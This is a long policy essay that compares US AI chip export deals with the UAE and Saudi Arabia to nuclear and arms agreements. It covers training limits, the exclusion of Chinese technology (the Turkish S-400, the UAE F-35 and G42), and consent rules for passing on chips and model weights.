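Ordinary reactor fuel has already had two-thirds of the enrichment work that bomb material needs. The time a plant needs to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb is called breakout time. If a plant's breakout time is a year starting from natural uranium, it would be less than four months starting from uranium enriched to 5 percent and about five weeks from 20 percent, ignoring the time to rearrange the centrifuges.

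Negotiators chose the enrichment limits of 5 and 20 percent, although no physical change at those levels separates peaceful uranium from dangerous uranium. The UAE promised not to enrich uranium even to civil levels. An AI activity could therefore be worth limiting even if no clear line separates its harmless forms from its harmful ones.

### Six candidates

The same four features can serve as a test for AI activities. In the table, a "frontier" model is one of the most capable at the time, and fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a small set of data.

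| Activity | Short step to danger | Few buyers need it | Separate from ordinary use | Easy to hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training frontier models | Yes, if the model has dangerous abilities | Yes, but some Gulf buyers want it | Partly: same chips, larger scale | The data centre no, the activity yes |
| Holding frontier weights | Yes | Partly: many can use a model remotely | No: a model can't run without them | Yes |
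| Fine-tuning that removes safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inference at scale | Depends on the use | No | No: it is the ordinary use | The data centre no, the use yes |
| Automated AI research | Possibly | Yes, for now | No | Yes |
| Making advanced chips | No: the maker still has to train a model | Yes | Yes | No |

Fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards scores highest as a counterpart to uranium enrichment. According to Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, this is easy and inexpensive. It resembles the final stage of enrichment, from 20 to 90 percent, but requires no facility comparable to a centrifuge plant. A government could promise to prohibit it and should probably do so. But it takes so little computing that inspectors would have almost nothing to look for, and a computing limit low enough to cover it would also cover companies that adapt models for their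 own customers.

Model weights are more like a stock of enriched uranium than like an enrichment plant. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which contains the best-known version of the enrichment analogy, finds no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of weights. Countries have often failed to build a bomb even with information about its design, whereas someone with the weights can skip the expensive training. A data centre in Abu Dhabi cannot run a model without holding its weights, so a buyer that gave up weights would also give up local inference. The realistic condition for weights is therefore the kind of custody that G42 already promises for its chips.

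Automated AI research means using AI systems to write code, run experiments and improve other AI systems. It could shorten the path from a useful model to a dangerous one, and a Gulf hospital or bank does not need it. But it is mostly inference and small experiments, so from outside it looks much like a software company's use of a coding assistant. Only someone who can read the operator's or the model provider's records has a good chance of telling the two apart.

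Gulf governments could easily promise not to make advanced chips, since very few companies can make them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reports that each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making AI chips depend on a single company. But a chip plant is closer to a centrifuge factory than to an enrichment plant. A buyer that promised not to build one would stay dependent on its supplier without accepting any limit on how it uses imported chips.

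Inference does not correspond to enrichment because nearly every buyer wants the chips for it. Training frontier models is a closer match because relatively few buyers need to do it, though it is not as easy to separate from other uses of the chips.

### Training as enrichment, inference as the reactor

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* compares the supply chains for enriched uranium and AI models. Miners turn uranium ore into a concentrate called yellowcake, which enrichment plants turn into fuel or bomb material. Manufacturers turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train models. Both processes are long, difficult, expensive and possible to monitor. The paper then corrects the analogy. Chips do the processing, so a single chip is more like a centrifuge, a data centre is like an enrichment plant, and the data are like the uranium that passes through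 it.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* reuses the comparison and adds a photograph of a 960-megawatt data centre campus beside the nuclear power station that supplies it. It argues that inspectors could detect and monitor both.

From here it is a short way to a condition for a compute deal. The buyer would give up large training runs and keep inference, just as the UAE gave up enrichment and kept its reactors. The argument needs four premises:

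1. Training creates a model's dangerous abilities, and inference only uses them.
2. Most buyers need only inference.
3. A buyer can do inference without having the means to train.
4. Inspectors can tell when a large training run is under way.

The first premise is roughly right, but inference now also contributes to training. Developers train new models on the answers of earlier ones and use models to help with research. This has a nuclear parallel, since reactors produce plutonium, which nuclear agreements deal with by controlling reprocessing. A compute deal could similarly restrict training on a model's answers. Enforcing this would be much harder, because the answers are ready to use as soon as the customer receives them, whereas the plutonium in spent fuel must first be separated.

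The second premise holds for most customers but perhaps not for the largest ones. In 2025, SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* described the planned Abu Dhabi campus as a hub for both training and inference. But according to Just Security, Saudi officials had begun to emphasise applications over training new models even before the war with Iran. This is thin evidence about how the Gulf will divide its computing power between training and inference. The operators do not appear to have published a split, and they could change it at short notice.

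A supplier can also influence how much its customers want to train their own models. Just as the UAE relies on foreign fuel, a country that gave up large training runs would want assured access to foreign models. Egan similarly urges Washington to support access to useful AI applications, partly to reduce demand for national frontier computing.

The third premise is the weakest. A reactor can't enrich uranium, but a cluster that runs models can usually train them too. Special chips might change this. Companies such as Groq and Amazon already sell chips designed mainly for inference, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that developers could probably repurpose some of them for training without much effort. To reassure inspectors, a chip would have to be deliberately designed to be bad at training, which the paper considers moderately feasible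 within one to four years. Until then, an operator can switch a suitable cluster from inference to training by loading different software, whereas even a country with a stock of reactor fuel needs months to enrich enough uranium for a bomb.

An agreement could limit the largest training runs by capping how many chips an operator may connect with fast links. Those runs need thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, while serving a model usually needs fast links among a much smaller group. Inspectors could check the cables and switches, and the agreement could also require the operator to report every large training run before it starts.

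A reporting system would need triggers for closer inspection, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests four: computing patterns that don't fit the declared work, credible reports of violations from outsiders, a missed report, and a training run above an agreed size. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* doubts that states would accept current techniques for monitoring their computing work, because the monitoring could expose other secrets. This problem is smaller in the Gulf wherever an American company operates the machines, since the company already has the records.

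The licences that the Commerce Department granted to G42 and Humain in November 2025 included reporting requirements, which the Middle East Institute has urged the department to publish. If those requirements cover large training runs, the US government already has an initial way to monitor them.

### Who rejects the comparison

Nuclear comparisons are common in writing on AI policy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) counts the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA among the strongest precedents for binding rules on AI.

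Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, compared selling advanced chips to China with supplying nuclear weapons to North Korea. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, called this "lunacy", according to NDTV's *Jensen Huang Slams Dario Amodei's 'Nukes To North Korea' AI Chip Analogy*. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua reports that Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Nvidia was not enriching uranium, and that China would eventually be able to make such chips itself. Huang has an obvious interest in selling chips. Amodei was comparing chips to finished weapons, so training could still resemble enrichment even if his analogy fails.

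Klyman and Piliero accept that nuclear technology and AI both depend on scarce physical inputs, but argue that nuclear power has hard lines between peaceful and military use, while no "mode" separates peaceful AI from harmful AI. The same AI system could help a scientist design a drug or a terrorist make a nerve agent.

They are right about AI, but they overstate how sharp the nuclear distinction between civil and military work is. They call reprocessing unique to bomb-making, yet the United States has given Japan advance consent to reprocess spent fuel for its civil programme, according to the Arms Control Association. Because the UAE has banned enrichment completely, inspectors don't have to judge what a particular plant is for. A ban on large training runs would work the same way, but the buyer would have to accept that it would stop some harmless models along with the dangerous ones.

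AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes two further differences. A country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, whereas the strategic value of AI grows by degrees. And AI has no input that suppliers can withhold as effectively as enriched uranium or plutonium. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced chips to China, and better algorithms reduce how many a developer needs.

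Enrichment also proceeds by degrees, and negotiators still manage to limit it, so the point about degrees is less damaging than it seems. The point about algorithms is much stronger. A limit on training would start to go out of date as soon as governments signed it, whereas negotiators can leave an enrichment limit alone for 30 years because the physics of a bomb doesn't change.

Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it helps to know in advance when a policy that worked for nuclear technology would fail for AI. A limit on training is a good place to look for such failures.

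### A limit on the size of training runs

An agreement could bar anyone in the buyer's country from training a model with more than a set number of operations (single additions or multiplications). The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already uses a threshold of this kind, 10²⁵ operations, to decide which general-purpose models face extra duties.

That is ten trillion trillion operations. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the 35,000 chips that Commerce allowed G42 to buy in 2025 could reach the limit in a little over three days, while a cluster of 1,000 such chips would need just under four months. An inspector who visited every few months could miss the fast run, and one who looked only for huge clusters would miss the slow one. The check would have to rely on continuous records, with visits to confirm them.

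Governments would also have to change the limit regularly. Egan reports that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could reach the same ability with an eighth of the operations after two years, and with less than a hundredth after five. The limit would therefore have to fall over time to keep a particular dangerous ability out of a country, but it could rise as the largest runs get bigger if the aim is to keep those runs in the United States and among its closest allies, as Egan proposes. A single number can't serve both aims for long, so the governments would have to choose between them.

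An operator could try to stay under the limit by splitting one large run into many small ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to dividing a bank deposit into amounts too small for the bank to report. The simplest way is to stop just below the limit, save the weights, and start a "new" run from them. A clause could prevent this by counting all the operations behind a model, including those behind any earlier model it started from. An operator could also spread the work over several cloud companies, which would then have to compare their records of that customer. But banks see every deposit because the money passes through them, while an owner that trains on its own machines has no intermediary to report the run. A cluster Humain runs for itself is therefore harder to check than one Microsoft runs for its customers.

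Distillation is harder to deal with. A developer asks a strong model many questions and trains a new model on the answers, for a fraction of the original cost. Egan says it is widely believed that the Chinese company DeepSeek drew on OpenAI's know-how for its R1 model, perhaps in this way. The new model could have many of the strong model's abilities and still fall well below the limit.

A clause could add the operations used to train the stronger model to the total. But the developer may not know that number, and AI models now write a lot of ordinary text, so an honest developer might exceed the limit by accident. It would be more practical to require the company that owns the stronger model to watch for customers who collect answers in bulk. The duty would then fall on an American supplier, and the buyer's government would only have to promise to help when the supplier found a violation.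 Even then, the limit would not affect models that anyone can download. Klyman and Piliero wrote in 2024 that many models just one generation behind the best were freely available.

The promise could also cover foreign tenants. Article 7 of the UAE's nuclear agreement applies to the country's whole territory. A training limit with the same scope would bind the American companies that reportedly stand to receive four-fifths of the chips, and might prevent them from training their largest models in Abu Dhabi. That would suit those who want frontier training to stay in the United States, but it would conflict with what the US government seems to have intended in 2025. According to the technology newsletter ChinaTalk, an unnamed official told The New York Times that the most powerful training facility in 2029 could be in the UAE.

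A limit that applied only to Emirati companies would not affect the American tenants, but it would also miss a Chinese company renting chips through an intermediary. The weights of a huge American model could still end up on a server in Abu Dhabi. A territorial limit would not stop Emirati companies from training abroad. ChinaTalk notes that Abu Dhabi's MGX planned a very large data centre in France.

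A better clause would cover all training in the UAE, whoever does it, and training abroad by companies that the Emirati government controls. The two governments could then consent in writing to let named tenants exceed the limit, much as the Saudi agreement allows enrichment only "if the parties agree in writing". If most of the computing power belonged to American tenants with that consent, the clause would work more like a licensing system than like the UAE's ban on enrichment.

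## Selling only to buyers who exclude Chinese and Russian technology

American officials have asked Gulf buyers to keep Chinese companies and equipment away from the AI chips they buy. They have made similar demands of countries that want the F-35, the stealth fighter the United States sells to close military partners. No published compute deal appears to limit training runs.

An exclusion condition restricts what else the buyer can own and whom else it can deal with. Nuclear agreements have rarely relied on one. India, for example, bought Russian reactors under the same waiver that allowed it to buy American ones.

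A supplier may have any of three purposes, and each needs different terms. To protect secrets, it has to keep the rival's equipment and staff far enough from its own product to prevent the rival from studying or copying it, but the buyer can still use them elsewhere. To deny the rival a market, it has to exclude the rival from the whole country. If it mainly wants political alignment, a public gesture by the buyer may be enough, such as selling its shares in a Chinese company, even if that protects no secret.

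These purposes can conflict. An official who worries about secrets might refuse to sell chips to a company with Chinese ties, while a colleague who wants to keep Huawei out of the Gulf might hurry to supply the same company. CNAS's *A Fight Among China Hawks Could Imperil U.S. AI Dominance* (2024) describes a "deep ambivalence" within the Biden administration about Microsoft's deal with G42.

### Turkey's S-400 and the F-35

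Turkey joined the F-35 development programme in 2002 and planned to buy as many as 100 aircraft. Turkish companies made more than 900 components and did an estimated six to seven percent of the programme's industrial work, according to *Turkey’s F-35 Comeback Bid Still Hinges On Getting Rid Of Russian S-400s* (Newdick, 2026).

In 2017 Turkey also agreed to buy the S-400, a Russian air-defence system that combines long-range missiles with powerful radars. The Turkish government says it urgently needed air defences after the United States denied it Patriot missiles, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump vows to 'always make' Erdogan happy on sanctions*.

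American officials thought the S-400 could collect data on how the F-35 appears on radar and pass it to Moscow, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Newsbeast's *Η Τουρκία διαπραγματεύεται τη μεταφορά των S-400 στα Ηνωμένα Αραβικά Εμιράτα*. The F-35's shape and coating send very little of a radar's energy back to it, and the pattern of what does come back, the aircraft's radar signature, changes with angle and frequency. An enemy radar would detect the aircraft only briefly in wartime, but an S-400 based in Turkey could gather data on Turkish F-35s in training for years, and its crews could learn from their own air force exactly where each aircraft had been. Western officials also worried about Russian technicians in Turkey and about connecting the S-400 to NATO's air defences. Turkey has repeatedly rejected these concerns.

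Russia began delivering the S-400 air defence system to Turkey in July 2019, and the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme within days. Turkey had formally accepted its first F-35 in Texas a year earlier, but the aircraft stayed in America. Congress then made the condition law in section 1245 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020, which prohibits the transfer of F-35s to Turkey while it possesses or operates the S-400. If Turkey gives up the system, the administration must certify this to Congress and then wait before it can hand over any aircraft.

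The United States then imposed sanctions in December 2020 under the Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act (CAATSA), a 2017 law that penalises significant deals with Russia's arms industry. The sanctions targeted Turkey's defence industry and several senior officials, and included restrictions on American export licences and financing.

Turkey lost its planned F-35 fleet and billions of dollars of expected work. The Pentagon had to qualify new suppliers and had largely phased out the Turkish ones by 2022. Turkey won American approval in 2024 to buy 40 new F-16s, an older fighter, though that purchase has moved slowly. It has also ordered 20 Eurofighter Typhoons and is developing its own stealth fighter, the Kaan.

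In July 2026 President Trump said in Ankara that he would lift the sanctions. Three months later he had taken no steps to lift them, according to Sözcü's *Ankara'da başka Washington'da başka konuştular*. The article quotes Secretary of State Rubio as saying that Turkey could not have the F-35s it had paid for until it resolved the S-400 question. On 1 December Trump announced that Turkey had agreed to "get rid of" the S-400s and would get the F-35s. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said that he and Rubio would first have to verify the transfer, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump says Türkiye willing to give up S-400s for F-35s*. The State Department told Newdick's publication that its position had not changed.

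By 3 December neither government had announced a recipient or a date. Turkey wants to settle the matter before Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. It has reportedly been talking to the UAE since July about taking the batteries, and Russia, which must approve any transfer, has said it could accept a "friendly third country". The UAE wants better air defences after Iran's attacks on the Gulf, but it has also tried to buy F-35s, so the transfer could create the same problem there that the batteries caused in Turkey.

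The exclusion achieved only some of its purposes. It protected the secret by keeping Turkish F-35s away from Turkish S-400s. But it did not stop Russia from making the sale, and for seven years it damaged relations with an ally instead of bringing that ally closer. The condition has lasted even though Trump wants to sell Turkey the aircraft. It is written into law, unlike the demands he dropped in the Saudi nuclear talks.

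### The UAE's F-35s

The UAE was a less clear-cut case because the Chinese equipment at issue was not a weapon. In November 2020, two months after the UAE signed the Abraham Accords, the Trump administration notified Congress of an arms package worth about $23 billion, including up to 50 F-35s. Gould (2020), in *Will Trump sell F-35s to the UAE?*, had written that the sale was moving at "breakneck speed" but might stall in Congress. An attempt to block it failed in the Senate that December.

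The Biden administration reviewed the package and decided to go ahead, but pressed for stronger protection against China. It was concerned about Huawei's equipment in the Emirati mobile network and about reports of Chinese military construction at a port near Abu Dhabi. Whoever controls a mobile network may be able to follow the phones of pilots and mechanics or intercept data passing near a base, although the network can't track a stealth aircraft as an air-defence radar can.

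In December 2021 the UAE told Washington that it would suspend the talks. An Emirati official cited technical requirements, restrictions on how the country could operate the aircraft, and the balance of costs and benefits. Huawei was therefore only part of the dispute, and the UAE might have suspended the talks even without the disagreement over Huawei. The same month, the UAE ordered 80 Rafale fighters from France.

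The UAE has kept talking to both China and the United States. In April 2024 it sent defence officials to Beijing and Washington within weeks of each other, according to *Emirati F-35 prospects languish amid high-stakes Chinese, US courting* (Gosselin-Malo, 2024). The United States named it a Major Defense Partner that September, but the F-35 deal was still frozen in July 2026. By then the Emirati armed forces could import advanced AI chips without a licence.

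The same objection has since come up over Saudi Arabia. Pentagon assessments warn that the kingdom's military ties with China and its Chinese telecoms equipment could give China access to F-35 technology under a planned $24 billion deal, according to Ynetnews' *US intelligence fears China could access F-35 technology in $24B Saudi deal* (2026).

### G42's break with Chinese suppliers

G42 had much closer ties to China than the Emirati air force did. *American National Security for Sale*, a report by Senate Banking Democrats, says that G42 built its infrastructure with Huawei and other Chinese companies, and that American officials had considered adding it to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign companies. According to Financial Times sources cited by Middle East Eye, American intelligence agencies learned in 2022 that G42 had provided technology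 to Huawei that China used to extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. When the Financial Times published the story in October 2025, FDD (2025) urged the administration to consider suspending further technology transfers to the UAE.

Under American pressure, G42 began removing Chinese hardware and selling its Chinese investments before Microsoft announced an investment in the company in April 2024. G42 wanted chips and faced the threat of losing access to American technology. As a partner, Microsoft could help it get more of that technology.

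Chavez describes the removal of Huawei equipment and the share sales as voluntary decisions that went beyond the Microsoft agreement. The agreement reportedly requires G42 to check its customers and exclude Chinese ones. A committee from the two companies is meant to review compliance every quarter. Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London, so it wouldn't have to sue G42 in an Emirati court. But the agreement appears to cover only the systems Microsoft runs inside G42's data centres. If G42 installed Chinese equipment beside servers it ran itself, Microsoft might have no claim.

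Outsiders have been able to confirm little of this. In 2024 the UAE blocked meetings between G42 and congressional staff who wanted to discuss such concerns, according to a Reuters report reposted in WebJosh's *UAE blocks meetings between AI firm G42 and U.S. congressional staffers*. The Senate Banking Democrats cite reporting that G42's China fund went to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm. If so, G42 no longer held the Chinese shares, but Emirati investors still did.

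The evidence about hardware is contradictory. Politico reported in July 2026 that Commerce Department staff had advised in 2025 against loosening controls on the UAE. They warned that G42 used Huawei equipment and services and relied on systems that outsiders could enter, according to a Russian summary of the report. Perhaps G42 had removed only some of its Huawei equipment, or the staff were relying on old information. A published audit could settle the question, but none appears to exist.

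American officials may know more than they have published. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, and the State Department acknowledged G42's "progress" on its secure environment in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The department also promised the UAE continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance", a condition that is hard to interpret without knowing who must demonstrate compliance.

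### What the chip terms of 2025 and 2026 ask

In May 2025 the White House said the UAE had promised to align its national security regulations further with America's and to protect American technology from diversion. Neither promise required the UAE to stop buying from China. Huawei and Alibaba Cloud were still operating in the country, and China was its largest trading partner, according to *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a Reuters report published by KSL. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Reuters that the UAE could deepen its technology partnership with Washington "while still preserving trade ties with China".

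Chavez expected the export licences to be stricter, with logs, audits, American rights of inspection, and bans on Chinese-origin technology and personnel. The Commerce Department has not published the conditions of the licences it granted that November, so the public cannot tell whether they included the bans.

The July 2026 Federal Register rule does not require G42 to exclude Chinese technology as a condition of access, but G42's own policy and its contract with Microsoft still restrict its dealings with China.

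Political alignment seems to have mattered more than exclusion in that decision. Hindustan Times reports that the UAE had carried out dozens of airstrikes against Iran, and that an American official said this showed the White House that it was a reliable ally. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, replied that being a good partner against Iran did not prove that the UAE could keep a data centre secure. Sobolik is right, because a country can fight beside the United States and still have Chinese equipment in its server rooms.

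Senator Elizabeth Warren raised a related objection in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), writing that the UAE was the only country in Country Group A:5 that belonged to none of the international groups that coordinate export controls. House members complained in a letter from the Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove that the Commerce Department had offered no evidence that the risk of diversion had fallen.

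The Commerce Department can also exclude a rival without requiring a commitment from the buyer. In May 2025 its guidance treated using Huawei's Ascend AI chips as a violation of American export controls, even by foreign companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025). In November 2026 the department restricted chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under American arms embargoes and added licence requirements for five more countries, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). It is harder for a favoured buyer to negotiate an exemption from general rules like these, but foreign governments have not agreed to help enforce them.

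### Why exclusion seemed to work better for chips

| | Turkey and the F-35 | The UAE and the F-35 | G42 and AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Not to possess or operate the S-400 | No public text | To exclude Chinese customers, under its contract with Microsoft; hardware and shares are a matter of company policy |
| Check | American officials must verify that the system has gone | Difficult across a national phone network | A committee of the two companies; no published outside audit |
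| Remedy | The law bars delivery of the aircraft | Washington can withhold the aircraft | Microsoft can seek penalties; Commerce can let access lapse in April 2027 |

The Turkish condition passes this test most easily, because an S-400 battery's large vehicles, radars and launchers are difficult to hide for long. Officials would still have to verify that Turkey had given up control of the batteries and not just moved them abroad.

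Although G42's promises were weaker, it did more of what Washington wanted than either air force did, partly because it had fewer alternatives. The Rafale and the Eurofighter lack the F-35's stealth, but an air force can defend a country with them. In 2024 G42 had no comparable substitute for Nvidia's chips on the scale it wanted, and without them its plans would have stalled.

G42 also had less to replace. Data-centre operators replace much of their hardware every few years, so removing Huawei's equipment early mostly means paying for new equipment sooner. A country that removes Huawei from its mobile network has to rebuild the network while millions of people are using it. Turkey can't sell its S-400s without Russia's permission, and giving them up means admitting that an expensive decision was a mistake.

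It is also easier for a company than for an army to change suppliers under foreign pressure. G42 could present its break with China as a business decision, whereas a government that lets Washington choose its air defences publicly concedes some of its sovereignty. The Emirati complaint about restrictions on operating the F-35 suggests how sensitive this was. Because the promise came from G42, the UAE could get American chips while keeping Huawei elsewhere in the country.

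But some of the apparent success with chips came from Washington asking for less. In the F-35 talks it was worried about a national phone network, whereas with chips it accepted changes at one company and published no proof that they were complete. If it had accepted similar assurances about the area around an Emirati air base, the F-35 talks might have ended differently.

The pressure on G42 was strongest while it was waiting for approval to receive American chips. In October 2025 Commerce approved chips for American companies in the UAE but not for G42, according to Semafor. Taking access away now will be harder. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) notes that the UAE invests heavily in American AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and that G42's American shareholders, Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, have influence in Washington and an interest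 in continued chip exports.

A future compute deal could be as precise as the Turkish condition. It could bar Chinese equipment, staff and remote maintenance from every site that holds American chips and from the networks connecting those sites. An outside auditor could compare the equipment in the racks with a list of serial numbers. Any promise to sell shares in Chinese companies would have to cover all companies under the same control as the company making it, so that moving a fund from one to another would not count as a sale.

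Such a clause would protect the chips but leave Huawei's phone networks and Alibaba's cloud in place. That would disappoint anyone who wants to deny China the Emirati market, but the UAE has already walked away from a deal for 50 stealth fighters that came with pressure over Huawei.

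## Consent before goods are passed on

Keeping Huawei out of a data centre achieves little if the owner can later sell the chips to a Chinese company. The United States therefore often requires a licence to transfer chips, just as it requires buyers of reactors and weapons to get its consent before they pass anything on. Passing goods on is called retransfer in nuclear and arms law and reexport in the chip rules.

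### The nuclear and arms clauses

In a 123 agreement, the buyer's government guarantees that supplied material and reactors will not go to unauthorised persons or, in the words of the U.S. Code, "beyond the jurisdiction or control of the cooperating party" without American consent. The buyer's government can move fuel between its own power stations without asking. According to Kerr and Nikitin, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also applies this condition whenever it licenses an export.

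The U.S. Code's *Subsequent arrangements* sets out the procedure for giving consent later. The Secretary of Energy decides, but needs the Secretary of State's agreement and must consult the Defense Department and the nuclear regulator. The Energy Department publishes a notice in the Federal Register, with a written finding that the transfer will not harm the common defence and security, and then waits at least 15 days. If any of these four agencies thinks the transfer might significantly contribute to proliferation, the State Department must write an assessment like the one for a new 123 agreement. The receiving country must also accept the conditions that apply to American exports.

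The Department of Energy must also report to Congress before it lets a buyer send spent fuel abroad for reprocessing or pass on more than 500 grams of the recovered plutonium. Five hundred grams is roughly a tenth of the plutonium in one large spent fuel assembly.

The Arms Export Control Act is stricter about who may hold the goods. Under the U.S. Code's *Eligibility for defense services or defense articles*, the buyer needs the President's consent to transfer "title to, or possession of" a weapon to anyone but its own officers, employees and agents. It therefore needs consent to lend a weapon or to hand one to a private company in its own country. In a government sale, the buyer accepts these terms when it signs the Letter of Offer and Acceptance.

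The President has less freedom to consent than the Secretary of Energy does. He may let a buyer pass on a weapon only if the United States would itself supply that weapon to the new country. For significant weapons, either the buyer must first make them unusable for military purposes or the new country must promise in writing not to pass them on without American consent.

| | Nuclear goods | Weapons from a government sale | AI chips |
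|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty | The buyer's government | The buyer's government | Whoever holds or ships the chips |
| When it applies | The goods leave the buyer's control or reach an unauthorised person | Anyone outside the buyer's government gets ownership or possession | The chips go to another country, or to a new user or use in the same one, and BIS requires a licence |
| Who consents | Energy, with State's agreement | The President | BIS |
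| What the new holder must promise | To accept the conditions on American exports | For significant weapons, not to pass them on without consent | Nothing, unless the licence requires it |

### How the chip rules follow the chips

An American chip remains under the jurisdiction of the Bureau of Industry and Security after it reaches Abu Dhabi, because the bureau's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* covers "all U.S. origin items wherever located". Sending the chip on to Egypt would be a reexport, and giving it to a new user in Abu Dhabi would be an in-country transfer. Whether either needs a licence depends on the type of chip, where it is going, who will use it and for what.

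Many of the most advanced chips are made in Taiwan. BIS covers them through the foreign direct product rule, which applies to certain foreign goods made with American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment was made with such technology. If a Taiwanese factory uses an American-designed etching machine to make an AI chip and ships the chip straight to Abu Dhabi, BIS has jurisdiction over the chip because of the machine, even though the chip has never been in the United States. The version of the rule for advanced chips applies to shipments anywhere in the world.

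Under a separate minimum-content rule, BIS generally doesn't control a foreign product if controlled American parts make up no more than 25 percent of its value, or 10 percent if it is being shipped to one of a few countries such as Iran. For example, a South Korean company might build a $200,000 medical scanner with $30,000 of controlled American parts. Since those parts make up 15 percent of the scanner's value, BIS would control its shipment to Iran but not to Brazil. The rule does little to help companies that build AI servers, since the chips usually account for far more than a quarter of the price.

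Arms law has a narrower exception for parts. A buyer can put minor American components into its own weapons and transfer those weapons to a NATO government or one of five other close partners without consent, if it notifies the United States within 30 days. This exception depends on trust in the recipient, while the minimum-content rule depends mainly on how much of the product is American.

### A government's promise or a claim on every holder

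In nuclear agreements, the buyer's government promises that goods will not be passed on without the supplier's consent. If an Emirati utility sent American fuel abroad without permission, the UAE would have broken its guarantee even if no official had approved the shipment. This gives the government a reason to use its customs officers and police to prevent such transfers. Foreign governments make the same kind of promise when they buy weapons from the US government. The State Department's regulations also restrict private holders of American weapons, so arms exports are controlled through both government promises and US regulations.

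The chip rules apply without any promise from the host government or the buyer, so they cover a trader in Dubai who buys a second-hand server. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), they also prohibit dealing in controlled goods while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur, and "knowing" includes being aware that a violation is highly probable. A trader who buys chips at a suspiciously low price could therefore break American law even if he had no part in smuggling them.

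This gives American officials a claim on people whom a 123 agreement would reach only through their own government. But the officials may have no way to enforce it. They can fine an American exporter or cut off a foreign company that needs American goods, but a shell company with no assets in the United States has little to lose. BIS officers working abroad must also act "to the extent possible, consistent with the applicable host nation government's laws". An officer who wants to look inside a warehouse in Dubai needs Emirati cooperation, which the public chip frameworks promise only in general terms.

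A good compute deal would use both methods. BIS would keep its legal authority over anyone who holds the chips, and the host government would promise to stop unauthorised transfers under its own law. The host government, which has the power to search warehouses on its territory, would then also have a duty to search them.

### Chinese owners abroad and approved users in the UAE

BIS also looks at who owns the company that receives a chip. On 31 May 2026 it confirmed that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, wherever the company operates. This includes the Brazilian subsidiary of a Chinese cloud company. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* reads the rule as also covering reexports and in-country transfers,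 so a Gulf company selling its used chips would need to check who owns the buyer.

The requirement dates from November 2023. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the AI Diffusion Rule later made it part of a worldwide licence requirement for the most powerful chips. When BIS decided not to enforce the Diffusion Rule, exporters therefore doubted that the older requirement still applied.

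Reuters described the guidance as closing a potential loophole that may have led companies to export chips to Chinese firms abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Moves to Close AI Chip Loophole for China Firms Abroad* (2026). BIS presented it as restating a rule that had never lapsed. Both accounts may be right, since some exporters could have shipped chips while the rule seemed unclear. BIS told genuine data-centre operators that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require them to stop using chips. It did not say how many chips had already reached Chinese firms abroad.

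An ownership rule is useful against a subsidiary whose company register lists a Chinese parent, but less so against a front company that hides its owner. It also does not by itself stop a Chinese customer from renting chips that someone else owns.

Under the UAE rule of July 2026, the final recipient (the "ultimate consignee") and all end users must be on the approved list for a transaction to go ahead without a licence. Morgan Lewis notes that this applies to reexports and transfers within the UAE as well as exports. Microsoft would therefore need a licence to sell surplus advanced servers to an unlisted Emirati bank.

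Transfers between approved recipients are much easier. As the rule is written, G42 could give chips to the Emirati armed forces without asking the US government, because BIS has approved both. BIS's bans on particular dangerous uses would still apply. A nuclear buyer can also move fuel within its own country without asking, but it has guaranteed that none of the fuel will be used for military purposes.

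### What counts as the product of a chip

The consent requirement in nuclear agreements extends to what the buyer makes with the goods. If either the reactor or its fuel came from the United States, the buyer needs American consent to send abroad the plutonium that forms in the fuel. Lawyers call such plutonium "derived material". Without this rule, a buyer could sell the plutonium without breaking its promise about the uranium.

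The closest thing an AI chip has to derived material is a model trained on it. A clause in the chip rules covers some of these models by treating a data centre as if it were a factory. If a data centre abroad uses advanced chips under BIS's jurisdiction, BIS also has jurisdiction over certain model weights produced there, wherever they go next. The clause still applies if the model is fine-tuned or compressed.

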